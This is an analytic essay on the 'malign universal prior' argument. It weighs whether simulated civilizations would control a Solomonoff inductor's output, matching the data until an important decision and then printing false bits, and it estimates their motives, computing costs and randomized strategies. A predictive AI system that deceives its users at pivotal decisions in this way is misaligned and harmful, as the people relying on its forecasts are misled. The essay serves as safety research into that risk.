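Cohen thought that most civilizations that tried to influence their output would do so to survive. They would try to keep the output correct because they feared that a wrong bit would end their simulation. While estimating program lengths in the exchange with Christiano, Cohen allowed 5 bits for a civilization's choice to mislead the users. This implies that 31 out of 32 (2⁵) civilizations that try to influence their output are trying to survive. The 5 bits were a guess, and Cohen gave a range of 1 to 12 bits, which would make between half and about one in 4,000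 of these civilizations manipulators.

Cohen's reasoning was partly political. Nearly everyone in a civilization can support keeping the world going. A faction that proposed to end it at a carefully chosen moment, for a small chance of doing good in a universe nobody had seen, would struggle to find allies.

If Cohen is right, the loss of 5 bits matters even if the manipulators have a 30-bit advantage over the intended model, because civilizations that only want to survive live in equally simple universes and have much the same advantage. Suppose the two groups together hold nearly all the inductor's probability, and the civilizations that only want to survive hold 31 times as much as the manipulators. Then 31/32 of the probability goes to the truth at the important prediction, and the manipulators shift the forecast by only about 3 percentage points.

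The manipulators could overcome their disadvantage by concentrating on important decisions, which the survivors have no special reason to do. If one decision in a thousand is important, as Xu guesses, this would give the manipulators 1000 times as much weight on those decisions, and so about 97% of the probability. This advantage would disappear if the survivors also concentrated on important decisions, perhaps because they expected people to run simulations mainly for important purposes.

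Christiano objected that the survivors have their metaphysics wrong, since nobody is running their program in the first place. On this view, a civilization that gets a bit wrong loses only its influence over the inductor. Cohen considered the point fairly tangential to their main disagreement and didn't answer it.

It is not tangential to the motive. Cohen's figure concerns what civilizations believe, so it could be right even if the belief is false, but 31 out of 32 would be a high rate of error among beings who may have had billions of years to think. On the other hand, a civilization doesn't need to be sure that it is in a simulation to be careful. Let *r* be its credence that a wrong bit would end its world, *F* the value of the future it would lose, and *G* the gain it expects in the target universe. Setting other costs aside, it should manipulate only if

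$$G>rF$$

If *r* is one in a million, the gain has to be worth more than a millionth of *F*, the value of the civilization's remaining future. That could rule out manipulation by a civilization that cares only faintly about other universes. But *F* shrinks as a civilization ages and uses up its energy, and Christiano's manipulators can wait until then by choosing output channels that start printing extremely late.

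A civilization might also manipulate in order to survive. If it believes it is running on somebody's hardware, it might want the users to keep the machine on or to run it somewhere more permanent. It could even accept the end of the current run if the users were about to start a longer one. This is close to the selfish reason the reader of Xu's post thought of. But it applies mainly in the running case, which cannot occur in a computable universe.

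In a passage marked as speculative, Xu also considers beings who want to make accurate predictions for their own sake. They would take on unimportant decisions that ordinary manipulators would ignore. If they concentrated on versions of the prior that favor their universe, they might outperform other programs there in the long run. Xu is unsure whether this would be harmful, but suggests that such beings might want to make the target universe more predictable.

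They could sometimes do this without printing a false bit. If users act on forecasts, each of two forecasts might come true if users read it, and the predictors could choose the one that led to the duller future. Otherwise, they would print the truth and take probability away from the manipulators, as the survivors do. Xu adds that guesses about what simulated beings prefer are likely to be wrong, which applies to all seven kinds of civilization in the table.

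| What the civilization wants | Do remote outcomes count? | Does more keep being better? | Does manipulation serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare anywhere | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the users would otherwise decide worse |
| More copies of itself or its kind | Yes, if a copy elsewhere counts | Often | Yes, if the users would build or run the copies |
| An unlimited amount of some good | Yes, unless the good has to be at home | Yes | Yes |
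| Things it can soon have enough of | Perhaps | No | Only while some wish about other universes remains |
| The good of its own region or people | No | Only at home | No, unless the users can affect its home |
| Survival as a simulated being | Only if they affect the simulation | Longer survival is better | Rarely. Accurate output is safer, except in a bid for a more secure home |
| Accurate prediction | Only as data to match | Yes | Rarely, and then to make the users' world more predictable |

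### How much another universe counts

Even a civilization that cares about every universe has to decide how much each one counts. There are infinitely many computable universes, so if the civilization gave them all the same positive weight, the total value would typically be infinite whatever it did, and it couldn't compare its options. It can avoid this by using weights that add up to 1. Then at most a thousand universes can have a weight of 1/1000 or more. Since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, very long programs must mostly get very little weight. This doesn't determine how fast the weights shrink, and some long programs could still get large weights.

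One natural way to weight universes is to use the universal prior, which halves a universe's weight for each extra bit in its description. Some proponents think of the weight as the probability that the universe is real, and others as how much they care about it. Either way, the civilization multiplies the value of an outcome by the weight, so its plan is the same.

A target universe that takes 20 more bits to specify than the home universe counts 2⁻²⁰ as much, or slightly less than a millionth. A billion happy lives there would count for about as much as 950 at home.

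The number of targets might make up for this. If ℓ₀ is the length of the shortest description of home and ℓᵢ that of target *i*, the targets together count for

$$R=\sum_i 2^{-(\ell_i-\ell_0)}$$

times as much as home, if each universe contains about as much of what the civilization values. When every target needs 20 more bits, *R* reaches 1 at about a million targets. At 30 more bits it takes about a billion. There is plenty of room for so many, because every extra bit doubles the number of possible programs while halving the weight of each. But most programs don't describe a universe with life in it, let alone one where people make important decisions with a suitable version of the prior.

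The answer depends on how unusual home is. Suppose a trillion inhabited universes have descriptions about as short as home's, and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, which is the cautious end of Xu's guess. That makes about a thousand targets, each counting as much as home. If there are only a million such universes, probably none is a target, and the civilization has to look among universes with longer descriptions, each of which counts for less. *R* also measures only how much the target universes matter, and manipulation might change only a small part of that.

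This way of weighing universes is a problem for Christiano's argument. The civilizations with the most influence over an inductor are in universes that are especially simple by its measure. If such a civilization uses the same measure, it will also give its own universe an especially large weight and most other universes very little, so it would have less reason than other civilizations to manipulate inductors elsewhere.

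Christiano's later story avoids this by giving the civilization a different standard of simplicity from the users'. Its inhabitants discover that a 22-state Turing machine describes all of their physics, but they see nothing profound in this. They have simulated vast numbers of civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with something like Turing machines, which they regard as a by-product of how computer science develops. They treat the discovery as a clue, since a universe with a very short description in someone else's language is what one would expect to find in that person's universal prior. They begin to take seriously the idea that they exist mainly in the imagination of somebody thinking about Solomonoff induction, whose universe is more meaningful than theirs. They still care a great deal about their own world, but they invest a tiny fraction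 of their resources in escaping from it.

The choice of description language can easily have a large effect on how much weight a civilization gives the target universe relative to its own. Translating a description into another language lengthens it by at most the length of the translation program, but that program may be long. Suppose a civilization's universe is 20 bits simpler than the target in the users' language but 20 bits more complicated in the civilization's own language. The civilization would then give the target about a million times as much weight as its own universe, but if it shared the users' language, it would give the target about a millionth as much.

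The story therefore gives the civilization both a strong position in the prior and a reason to value the users' universe above its own. The weak point is the assumption that some universes are more meaningful than others. The inhabitants must believe that strangers' lives matter more than their own because of how long it takes to describe the physics around them. This is an odd belief, since pain is presumably as bad in a complicated universe as in a simple one. Some weighting may be unavoidable when there are infinitely many universes, but that is not a reason for a civilization to rank its own low.

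A civilization might also prefer certain universes for what they contain. One commenter on Xu's post suggested that manipulators could favor our universe because they value the life in it, which would make their simulation of it easier to specify. The commenter thought that if this outweighed the manipulators' own complexity, it would be an argument that we live in a simulation. Xu replied that a universe with life might well be valuable to some civilizations elsewhere, and that the argument required only that someone could simulate ours. Such a preference would leave far fewer candidate universes, since most computable universes have no life.

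### Whether specific values can get through

A sceptical commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubted that the inhabitants of a simple universe have anything to pass on. The commenter argued that a short program can specify only some laws and a starting state, so the most the inhabitants could do is get some kind of life that might evolve in their universe into ours. The commenter compared this to humans spending a billion years trying to trick God into re-creating slime moulds after we are gone. Intelligent beings, the commenter argued, care about what distinguishes them from their neighbors, which the program doesn't include. Even if it did, the commenter thought their opposing wishes would cancel out. The commenter suggested that they might find it more satisfying to send a message, such as an obscene one addressed to God.

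Xu replied that the inhabitants need only realise that their universe is computable, that they care about their values even after they die, and that a one-time calculation might bring an enormous benefit. This explains why they might bother, but doesn't directly explain how their particular values would reach the target universe.

Xu's answer to the earlier objection about program length also applies here. The program doesn't have to specify the inhabitants' values, just as it doesn't have to specify their plan to deceive. A short program that runs for long enough can produce a civilization with a detailed literature and very particular tastes. The civilization then chooses the bits that go through the output channel and can make them reflect its tastes as closely as it likes. Anyone who suggests that the civilization could send a message already accepts most of this, because sending a message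 involves choosing the output.

How much the civilization can send depends on what the users ask for. If they ask for one bit and check it straight away, the civilization can only influence a choice between two options. If they ask for a forecast of everything a person in a sealed room will write in a year, and act on it before the year is over, the false part could be as long as a book and could include the design of a machine that pursues the civilization's aims.

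The objection has more force if the simple universe contains chance. A deterministic program has a single history, so only one set of values prevails at any given time. If chance events affect which values prevail, the program must read extra bits to settle them, and the universe's weight is divided among the possible histories. Suppose a thousand different sets of values could prevail, all equally likely. Each gets a thousandth of the weight, a loss of about 10 bits. A wish for more of one's own kind arises in nearly every history but still loses some weight, because each civilization wants more of a different kind. A concern for welfare anywhere loses much less, provided that it arises in most histories and the civilizations in them agree on what welfare is.

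## Add up the costs

A program's running time doesn't affect its weight in the universal prior, but the inhabitants of a simulated universe have to use their own resources for whatever they compute. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that manipulation might take too much computing power to be worthwhile, since a civilization could use that power to get things it values at home.

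Christiano's 2021 story about the inhabitants of the 22-state Turing machine is the best guide to the resources this influence would require. It describes the work involved but gives hardly any estimates of how much each part would take.

### The work involved

The inhabitants must first learn their own physics well enough to write it as a short program. They would have to rely on experiment and theory, as human physicists do, because there are too many candidate programs to test. A Turing machine with 22 states and two symbols has 44 rules with 88 possible settings each, so there are about 4 × 10⁸⁵ such machines, and testing one means running a universe. Most civilizations would do much of this physics anyway, so the only extra work manipulation requires is the last step, translating the result into formal languages that strangers might use. Some will find it too hard. Christiano answers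 that if nine in ten fail, manipulators as a group lose only a factor of ten in weight, or just over 3 bits. He accepts that many separate obstacles of that size would matter.

The civilization next needs to survey other universes to learn who uses inductors, what decisions they face, how they define the prior and how they connect it to their sensors. Its earlier simulations of other civilizations give it a head start.

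The civilization then has to work out which bits to send. For each target, it needs the data the inductor will receive and a false continuation that will change the decision in the way the civilization wants. Ideally, it would sample civilizations at random and collect the inputs to their inductors, favoring the most valuable and receptive targets. Christiano thinks this would probably take too much computation to do literally, which would leave the civilization with a scientific project lasting billions of years.

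Finally, it has to build and run machinery that controls the likely output channels. Christiano's examples include extremely high-energy physics experiments, structures large enough for a simple rule to pick out, and vast numbers of cameras. The machinery has to be accurate because one wrong bit eliminates the hypothesis. If the message is a megabyte long and the machinery gets one bit in a million wrong, the chance of sending it perfectly is about one in 3,000, a loss of between 11 and 12 bits.

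Speed may also be a problem. Xu notes that one of the simplest channels in the Game of Life is a single cell read at every tick. A civilization there couldn't simulate the Earth that fast, but it could run the simulation beforehand, store the results and broadcast them later. It may still be impossible to build a machine that sets a cell to any chosen value at every tick, in which case the civilization would have to use the simplest channel it can control.

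| Expense | When the civilization pays | Does it grow with the number of targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning its own physics | Once, and mostly for other reasons | No |
| Surveying other universes | Mostly once | Slowly, if general knowledge can replace simulation |
| Working out the bits to send | Once for each target | Yes, though targets in the same universe can share a simulation |
| Building and running the machinery | Once to build, then continually | With the number of channels and the length of the messages |
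| Giving up other uses of the resources | For as long as the work lasts | As much as the other expenses do |

The last row is another way of measuring the other four, so adding it to them would count the same resources twice. The exception is anything the civilization must leave unused. For example, if it sets aside the region around the first live cells, it loses whatever else it could have built there.

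Cohen thought the machinery would require far greater sacrifices than Christiano supposed. If a simple region supplied the bits, Cohen argued, some simpler program could print them without containing a civilization. The inhabitants should therefore expect their output to come from the complicated parts of their world. To control it, they would have to disrupt things they value, because they couldn't confine the changes to a region no one cared about.

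Christiano answered that many programs contain the same civilization and differ only in their output channels. The civilization can ignore channels that would take too many resources to control and use those that start very late, or that print only under conditions it can bring about. This seems right about the resources needed. Cohen's reasoning applies to a civilization whose output has already been matching somebody's data, whereas Christiano's civilization is looking for channels that haven't started.

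It is less clear how many channels the civilization needs to control. Xu suggests that very small regions might be enough, because weight falls so quickly with complexity. If there were one controllable channel at each length, the ten simplest would have 99.9% of the total weight. But the number of possible descriptions doubles with every extra bit. If the number of controllable channels grew as fast, the civilization would need about a billion channels with descriptions 30 bits longer than the simplest one's to match that one's weight. The story's civilization uses many channels at once, which is feasible only if controlling most of them takes as few resources as Christiano expects.

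### Sharing the cost of the survey

Xu treats the survey as a relatively fixed cost that a civilization can spread over many universes. If the survey costs *F*, each target costs a further *m*, and there are *n* targets, then the average cost per target is

$$\frac{F}{n}+m$$

Suppose *F* is a billion units of computing and *m* is 10. A civilization with one target uses just over a billion units on it, while a civilization with a billion targets uses an average of 11 units per target.

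Much of what a survey discovers would be useful in this way. For example, the civilization in the story needs to find out only once how common Turing machines are, and it can broadcast a finished calculation through as many channels as it likes.

But if suitable versions of the prior are as rare as Xu guesses, the survey might not take a fixed amount of computation. A civilization that simulates inhabited universes one after another has to go through a million to a billion histories to find each suitable target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of targets. It stays nearly fixed only if the civilization learns enough from the early simulations to rule out most later candidates without running them. That might be possible, because a society's choice of formal language may depend on broad features of its mathematics, but nobody has shown it.

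Adding targets also reduces the weight for each one. Each channel prints one stream of bits, and a stream that matches one inductor's data will almost certainly diverge from unrelated data within a few dozen bits. The civilization has to divide its channels among its targets, or choose between targets at random, so doubling the number of targets reduces the weight for each by about one bit, and having a million targets reduces it by about 20 bits. The loss is smaller if the users' versions of the prior favor different channels, since the civilization can then send each group the stream meant for it.

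### Predictions that depend on exact history

Christiano thinks the hardest part is predicting data that depend on the exact course of history. If the users have a megabyte of camera readings, and the civilization has simulated their world well enough to predict all but one bit in a thousand, it still has to guess about 8,000 bits. Each guess halves its weight, so the first 30 or 40 guesses would cancel an advantage of 30 or 40 bits.

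The intended model avoids this problem because it runs the true laws exactly, however long that takes. If the target universe contains true randomness, the random bits reduce the weight of both hypotheses equally. The civilization's hypothesis loses weight relative to the intended model on bits that follow from the target's laws and starting state but require more computation than the civilization can do.

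Simulating only the Earth would still take a lot of computation. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests that the simplest way to specify the Earth's initial conditions is to give the laws and initial conditions of the universe and then the Earth's location. That description is short, but to get the Earth's initial conditions from it, the civilization would have to compute the history that leads to them.

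Users might even benefit from the difficulty of simulating their history. Xu imagines them letting very precise historical data determine which version of the prior they use. A civilization that lacks the resources to reproduce those data won't know which version to prepare for, so it loses the advantage of concentrating on suitable users. Xu points out that this assumes precise history is hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. It also assumes that civilizations can't coordinate.

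Christiano replies that the problem of exact history doesn't protect users who only reason about the prior, because they can't tell any better than the civilization whether its simulation is historically exact. He grants that this problem could still make the true universal prior benign once somebody conditions it on real data.

That concession weakens the reply. Users can recognize that reproducing history exactly takes a lot of resources without checking a simulation. If they have good reason to believe few civilizations have enough resources to do it, they should give manipulators less weight. They are also trying to estimate the true prior, so if it is benign, better reasoning should bring them closer to that conclusion. Christiano's reply works for users who can't settle the question, or who stop thinking before they do. A civilization that expected its users to reason well would have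 less reason to devote resources to influencing them.

His other reply is that how demanding a simulation is depends on the resources of the universe running it. Small universes don't need to be able to simulate ours if very large ones can and some of their inhabitants care about small universes. He suggests judging size by something like the largest 1% of universes in the prior. Restricting the argument to those universes reduces the advantage by about 7 bits. If only one in a thousand of their civilizations cares about small universes, that removes another 10, so an advantage of 30 bits falls to 13.

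This is the stronger reply, because a large universe doesn't need a long description. The rules of the Game of Life are just as short on an infinite grid as on a small one. But the reply only works if the inhabitants can use the space and the universes they simulate are small by comparison.

### Whether small universes run out of room

A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that a small world trying to interfere with as many others as possible would "run out of room". This could be a problem of numbers or of computing power.

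The problem of numbers arises because adding 100 bits to a program's length multiplies the number of possible programs by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The inhabitants of the shorter programs could never attend to more than a tiny fraction of the longer ones. The commenter conceded that very rational agents might coordinate to manipulate some small fraction of worlds, but thought this would be hard and would matter only to those worlds.

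The civilizations don't need to reach every program, though, since most contain no inductor. Cohen's exchange with Christiano also shows why being hard to find doesn't fully protect a user. Suppose each civilization can target only 1% of the suitable users. If civilizations choose different users, about 1% of them will still target any given user, and their combined weight will be only about 7 bits lower than if every civilization did.

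Another commenter on Xu's post complained that nobody had counted the "pigeons" (the civilizations in short programs) and the "holes" (the people who use the prior to make decisions). The commenter added that the people using the prior need universes that allow huge computations, so they might live in the same universes as the manipulators.

Limited computing power is harder to get around. A civilization that can carry out only *C* operations can't reproduce a history that takes more than *C* operations to compute, unless there is a shortcut. This limits universes with little computing power, but not every universe with a short description, because a short program can describe a universe with unlimited space and time.

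So a civilization can target only histories that it has enough computing power to simulate up to the moment of decision. Most civilizations therefore can't target users who do enormous calculations. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant concludes that manipulation needs a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. Someone replies that such gaps are extremely common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, and the manipulators only have to use a more efficient one than the inductor does. But a better prediction algorithm doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate the users' past. The easiest targets would be people who do little computing and act on the prior early in their history.

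### How much a universe can compute

Physicists have estimated the limits for our own universe. The MIT researcher Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that limits how many operations a system can perform per second. The limit is 2*E*/πħ, where *E* is the system's energy and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd applies this to all the matter that could have affected us since the Big Bang. To within a factor of ten or so, the total comes to

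$$\left(\frac{t}{t_P}\right)^2\approx 10^{120}$$

where *t* is the age of the universe and *t*ₚ is the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Lloyd estimates that matter can store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. For comparison, Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the world's computers over two years, made in the early 2000s, was 10³¹ operations. *The Observer World* (2026) gives similar cosmic limits of about 10¹²¹ operations and 10¹²² bits.

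Lloyd points out that these figures are also lower bounds on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. A civilization in a universe just like ours would have to turn all its matter into a computer to reproduce a single history like ours. It couldn't search through a million such histories, and it would have no matter left for machinery or its own people.

Waiting wouldn't make much more computation available. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much a civilization in our universe could compute in its entire future. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter eventually moves out of reach, so a civilization could collect only about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The expansion also sets a temperature below which a computer can't cool itself without constantly using energy, and that temperature determines the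 minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, close to Lloyd's figure for the past.

A commenter on Xu's post made a rougher calculation about searching for programs by brute force. If every atom could check one Turing machine per Planck time until the universe runs down in about 10¹¹⁰ years, the search would cover about 2⁸⁰⁰ machines, or descriptions of up to about 800 bits. (The comment equates 2⁸⁰⁰ with 10²⁵⁰, but it is about 10²⁴¹.) Even this is far too generous, because Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations would cover only about 400 bits at one operation per machine, and checking a machine that simulates a universe would take more than one operation.

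The commenter concluded that running anything like the universal prior may be impossible for any non-trivial model. Brute force does look hopeless in our universe, both for people who want to use the prior and for a civilization looking for targets. But the calculation doesn't limit what someone could work out by reasoning. Christiano's civilization learns its physics that way, and most realistic users would approach the prior that way too.

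These limits don't carry over to universes with different physics either. Lloyd's limit depends on Planck's constant, the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Krauss and Starkman derive theirs from accelerating expansion, and they calculate that the limit would be much tighter if the acceleration increased with time.

The Game of Life on an infinite grid has none of these constants. Influence can travel at most one cell per tick, so after *t* ticks a civilization can have used an area proportional to *t*² and a total number of cell updates proportional to *t*³. This total has no upper limit, and after 10⁴⁰ ticks it would be around 10¹²⁰. A computer built out of Life cells would need a great many updates for each useful operation, but its builders could make up for this by waiting, since ten times as long gives them a thousand times as many updates. If they can keep expanding and the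 output channel starts late enough, any fixed amount of computation eventually becomes a negligible fraction of what they have.

If exact history matters, the manipulators must live in universes with far more computing power than ours. This makes their motive harder to judge, because Christiano's evidence for it comes from our own civilization, which could never have enough computing power to do what he describes. We have to guess whether beings with almost unlimited computing power would want the same kinds of things we do.

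## Estimate the return and how much effort it justifies

A civilization gains from manipulation only when somebody in a target universe decides differently because of it. Let *V*ᵢ be the value, by the civilization's own standards, of changing decision *i* from what the users would have done to what it prefers, after allowing for how much it cares about that universe. Let *s*ᵢ be its share of the inductor's probability when the decision comes. The return is then

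$$\text{Return}=\sum_i V_i\,s_i$$

This resembles Christiano's rule for choosing targets, but it uses the share instead of the weight that the local prior gives to the civilization's universe and channel. The share starts from that weight but also depends on how well competing hypotheses have fitted the data.

Multiplying by the share assumes that the effect is proportional to the shift in the forecast. Real users may instead act only when a forecast passes some threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a share of 40% has no effect, while 60% has the full effect. But if the civilization thinks every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a share of 40% has a 40% chance of being enough, so the formula gives the right average.

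The civilization may not know which decision it would prefer. Nostalgebraist doubts that it has the resources to find out, because it would have to forecast the users' world over an extremely long period that its simulation hasn't reached. One commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess, without building a copy of the government, how officials will decide whom to trust. This is a good answer about how to win trust, but a weaker one about how to use it. If the civilization picks the better option 60% of the time, and a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, its expected gain is 0.6*V* − 0.4*V*, or a fifth of *V*.

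### How the share depends on the odds

One sceptic doubted that anybody would devote an entire civilization to shifting our beliefs infinitesimally. Whether the shift is infinitesimal depends on the odds *R* between the manipulators' hypotheses and the intended model once the data are in. If no other hypothesis matters,

$$s=\frac{R}{1+R}$$

In Christiano's example, the odds are 1000 to 1 in the manipulators' favor, which gives them 99.9% of the probability. If they halve their effort and so halve their weight, the odds fall to 500 to 1, but their share falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.8%.

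Returns diminish this way only when the odds are already good. At odds of 1 to 1000, the share is about 0.1%, and halving the effort halves it. So manipulators who are well ahead of the intended model can save most of their effort and lose little, but those well behind can't.

Christiano believed manipulators were well ahead. In 2016 he thought it plausible that they start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's total weight, which is a lot for any hypothesis about one particular sensor. He also expected their weight to grow on average as data come in. If a civilization imitates the whole mixture of data that inductors receive before important decisions, no other forecast can have a better average logarithmic score across those decisions. This score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Cohen accepted this argument only for civilizations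 that had gained control of their output and made it match that mixture, and he thought those started with far less weight.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth expects the manipulators' advantage to be modest at first and to shrink with time. Short descriptions can single out only a limited number of moments as pivotal, so pivotal moments become rarer. Each one that passes without interference is evidence that nobody will interfere. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, had argued that the manipulators could avoid this loss by stopping each simulation some time after interfering, then using the same computers to start a new one from an undisturbed copy of history. Wyeth still expects users to learn eventually that they are not in such a simulation, but concedes that this could take many years.

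Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests only that manipulators might control "some non-trivial fraction" of a prediction. That might be enough to worry the users, but it wouldn't let the manipulators cut their effort much without losing influence. With a 10% share the odds are 1 to 9, and halving the effort makes them 1 to 18, a share of about 5%.

### The dispute over acting at random

In Christiano's story, the civilization's most important way to save resources is to leave the attempt to chance. It might attempt manipulation with a probability of only 1%, and otherwise use its resources for other purposes. This reduces the resources it expects to use on manipulation by 99%, but also reduces the weight of its hypothesis by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Christiano doubted that the civilization would give up even those 7 bits, but wanted to show how few resources an attempt could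 require.

Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the benefit along with the effort. If a pair of shoes costs $100, more than you will pay, you could buy them with a probability of 1%. You would spend $1 on average, but you would have only a 1% chance of getting the shoes. More generally, tossing a coin to choose between two plans gives you the average of their values, which can't be higher than the value of the better plan.

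Cohen also thought the coin toss was a strange way for purposeful beings to behave. People who give a cause 1% of their concern don't usually draw lots for a 1% chance of caring about nothing else. Cohen gave the example of choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1. A sensible player takes the 0.9, and wouldn't toss a coin and then act as if it had revealed the gamble's outcome. If Christiano's story replaced good judgment with chance at several points, each replacement would take bits to specify, and the inhabitants' goals would explain very little of what they did.

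Christiano answered that the users' forecast depends on the *probability* that the civilization manipulates. The weight of the civilization's hypothesis is proportional to that probability, but the forecast isn't, because it is a ratio of weights. Similarly, a tax office that audits 3% of returns at random may deter most cheating for a small part of the cost of auditing everyone, because taxpayers respond to the chance of an audit and have to file before they know whether they will be audited.

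If a civilization's universe involves chance, the civilization can influence the universal prior by acting with only some probability. Some of the extra bits that the program reads determine the coin toss, and *M*(*x*) includes every possible value of those bits. In 1% of the histories, by weight, the civilization does the work and prints the message, and those histories together shift the forecast in the target universe. The civilization does the work in only 1% of its histories, but the decision in the target universe is changed for the other 99% too.

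This reply works only if the inductor's beliefs respond to the civilization's whole policy. Suppose the manipulators would get odds of 1000 to 1 if the civilization were certain to try, but it tries with a probability of 1%. An inductor that takes account of the policy gives them odds of 10 to 1, which is a 91% share, so the return is 0.91*V*. But if the inductor simulates a single history until after the coin toss and bases its beliefs on that history alone, the civilization has a 1% chance of a 99.9% share and a 99% chance of nothing. Its expected return is then just under 0.01*V*, as in Cohen's example of the shoes. Simulating more histories brings the inductor closer to the first case. With 100 histories, there is a 63% chance that at least one includes an attempt.

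The civilization must also keep to its policy once it knows how the coin landed. The inhabitants of an unlucky history have to do all the work, and they may be tempted to toss again. If the inductor predicts that they would, it will expect attempts in only one history in 10,000.

A deterministic universe has no chance events for its inhabitants to use. They could consult something that looks random, such as a distant digit of pi, but the same program would give the same answer every time. The policy would then have to cover many similar civilizations in different universes, each using a different digit, so that about 1% of them made the attempt. That works only if they reason alike and the inductor treats them as a group.

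A simpler way to save resources, which doesn't involve chance, is to run fewer output channels. Suppose a civilization controls ten channels, each taking one more bit to describe than the last, and all ten take the same resources to run. The simplest has about half of their total weight. If the ten together give odds of 1000 to 1, the civilization could abandon the other nine and still have odds of about 500 to 1, a share of 99.8%. This would save 90% of the resources. So Cohen's objection to coin tosses doesn't defeat Christiano's wider point that a civilization with a large advantage can do less and still keep most of its influence. However, a civilization that has cut back to a single channel can't save any more in this way.

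### The best probability of trying

How much less should it do? A simple model gives a rough answer. It is only an illustration, and neither Christiano nor Cohen proposed it. Suppose there is one target, the intended model is the only competitor, and the inductor responds to the civilization's policy. Let *V* be the value of the decision and *C* the full cost of manipulation. Let *R* now be the odds the civilization would have if it were certain to try, and let *p* be the probability that it does. Its expected net gain is

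$$W(p)=V\,\frac{Rp}{1+Rp}-Cp$$

Raising *p* slightly changes the net gain at the rate

$$\frac{VR}{(1+Rp)^2}-C$$

The first term shrinks as *p* grows, because there is less of the inductor's probability left to win. The civilization should therefore raise *p* until the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$p^*=\frac{\sqrt{VR/C}-1}{R}$$

This applies when *VR* is greater than *C* and the result is at most 1. If *VR* is not greater than *C*, the civilization shouldn't try at all. If the result is above 1, it should try for certain.

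Suppose *R* = 1000 and the prize is worth as much as the civilization would give up by trying for certain, so *V* = *C*. The square root of 1000 is about 31.6, which makes *p*\* about 3%. The odds are then about 31 to 1, and the share is about 97%. The civilization gives up 0.03*V* on average and gains about 0.94*V* net. If it tried for certain, it would give up *V* for a return of 0.999*V* and gain nothing.

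Substituting *p*\* into the formula for the net gain gives

$$W(p^*)=\left(\sqrt{V}-\sqrt{C/R}\right)^2$$

so manipulation is worthwhile whenever *V* is greater than *C*/*R*. With odds of 1000 to 1, the prize needs to be worth only slightly more than a thousandth of the full cost.

| Odds if it surely tries (*R*) | Prize compared with full cost | Best probability of trying | Share | Net gain | Net gain if it surely tries |
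|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | *V* = *C*/100 | 0.2% | 68% | 0.47*V* | −99*V* |
| 1000 | *V* = *C* | 3% | 97% | 0.94*V* | About 0 |
| 1000 | *V* = 100*C* | 32% | 99.7% | 0.99*V* | 0.99*V* |
| 10 | *V* = *C* | 22% | 68% | 0.47*V* | −0.09*V* |
| 1 | *V* = *C* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5*V* |
| 0.1 | *V* = 100*C* | 100% | 9% | 0.08*V* | 0.08*V* |

The civilization doesn't need to find the best probability exactly. In the second row of the table, trying with a probability of 1% gives a net gain of 0.90*V*, and 10% gives 0.89*V*. Being wrong by a factor of three in either direction loses only about 5% of the prize.

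Economising reduces the manipulators' lead over the intended model. When *V* = *C*, their odds fall to roughly the square root of what they could have been, so a 30-bit advantage becomes one of about 15 bits, which is still odds of more than 30,000 to 1. If they expected to lose more bits for other reasons, they would start from a lower *R* and choose a higher *p*.

Christiano named two circumstances in which his point about diminishing returns could fail. Many other manipulators might be trying to control the same data, or some honest hypothesis might have much more weight than the intended model. Such a hypothesis lowers *R*. For example, if it had 100 times as much weight, odds of 1000 to 1 would become about 10 to 1. The best probability would rise from 3% to about 22% when *V* = *C*, and the net gain would fall by half. Rival manipulators are harder to include because how hard each one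 should try depends on what the others do.

### Bounded values and fixed costs

In the model, a large enough prize can justify an attempt even when the odds are very poor. Suppose *R* is one in a million but *V* is ten million times *C*. The share would be about a millionth, worth about 10*C*, so the civilization should try for certain. This resembles other arguments in which an enormous prize makes up for a tiny chance of winning, and many people distrust all such arguments.

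A civilization with bounded values wouldn't reason this way, because there is a limit to how good it thinks any outcome can be. If nothing in another universe could be worth more than 1000*C* to it, an attempt at odds of one in a million would return at most about *C*/1000 on average, so it would not bother. This limit makes hardly any difference at good odds. At 1000 to 1, an outcome worth 1000*C* still justifies trying with a probability of almost 100%.

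Bounded values may also make the cost *C* very small for a civilization that already has nearly everything it wants in its own universe. But if a single bound covers its values across all universes, that success also leaves it less to gain in the others. *V* then shrinks along with *C*, and the case for manipulation may be no stronger than before.

Leaving the attempt to chance saves nothing on costs that the civilization has to pay in every history. Suppose it must survey other universes before it can decide whether to manipulate, and let *F* be the cost of that survey. Subtracting *F* from the net gain doesn't change the best value of *p*, but the project is now worth starting only if

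$$F<\left(\sqrt{V}-\sqrt{C/R}\right)^2$$

With *R* = 1000 and *V* = *C*, the survey is worth doing if it costs at most 0.94*V*. If the prize is only a hundredth of the full cost, the limit falls to 0.47*V*, which is less than half a percent of *C*. Fixed costs therefore matter most to the civilizations for which a small probability of trying looked most attractive. They also rule out very small attempts, so as the prize grows, the best policy jumps from doing nothing to making a serious attempt in some fraction of histories.

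The civilization could avoid much of this by tossing the coin before the survey, so that it conducts the survey only in the histories where it might act on the results. But it would then have to choose *p* before it knew *V* or *R* accurately. Since an error of a factor of three does little harm, an early guess might be good enough. However, before the survey the civilization might easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which would be much more serious.

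### Whether any plan can beat a guess

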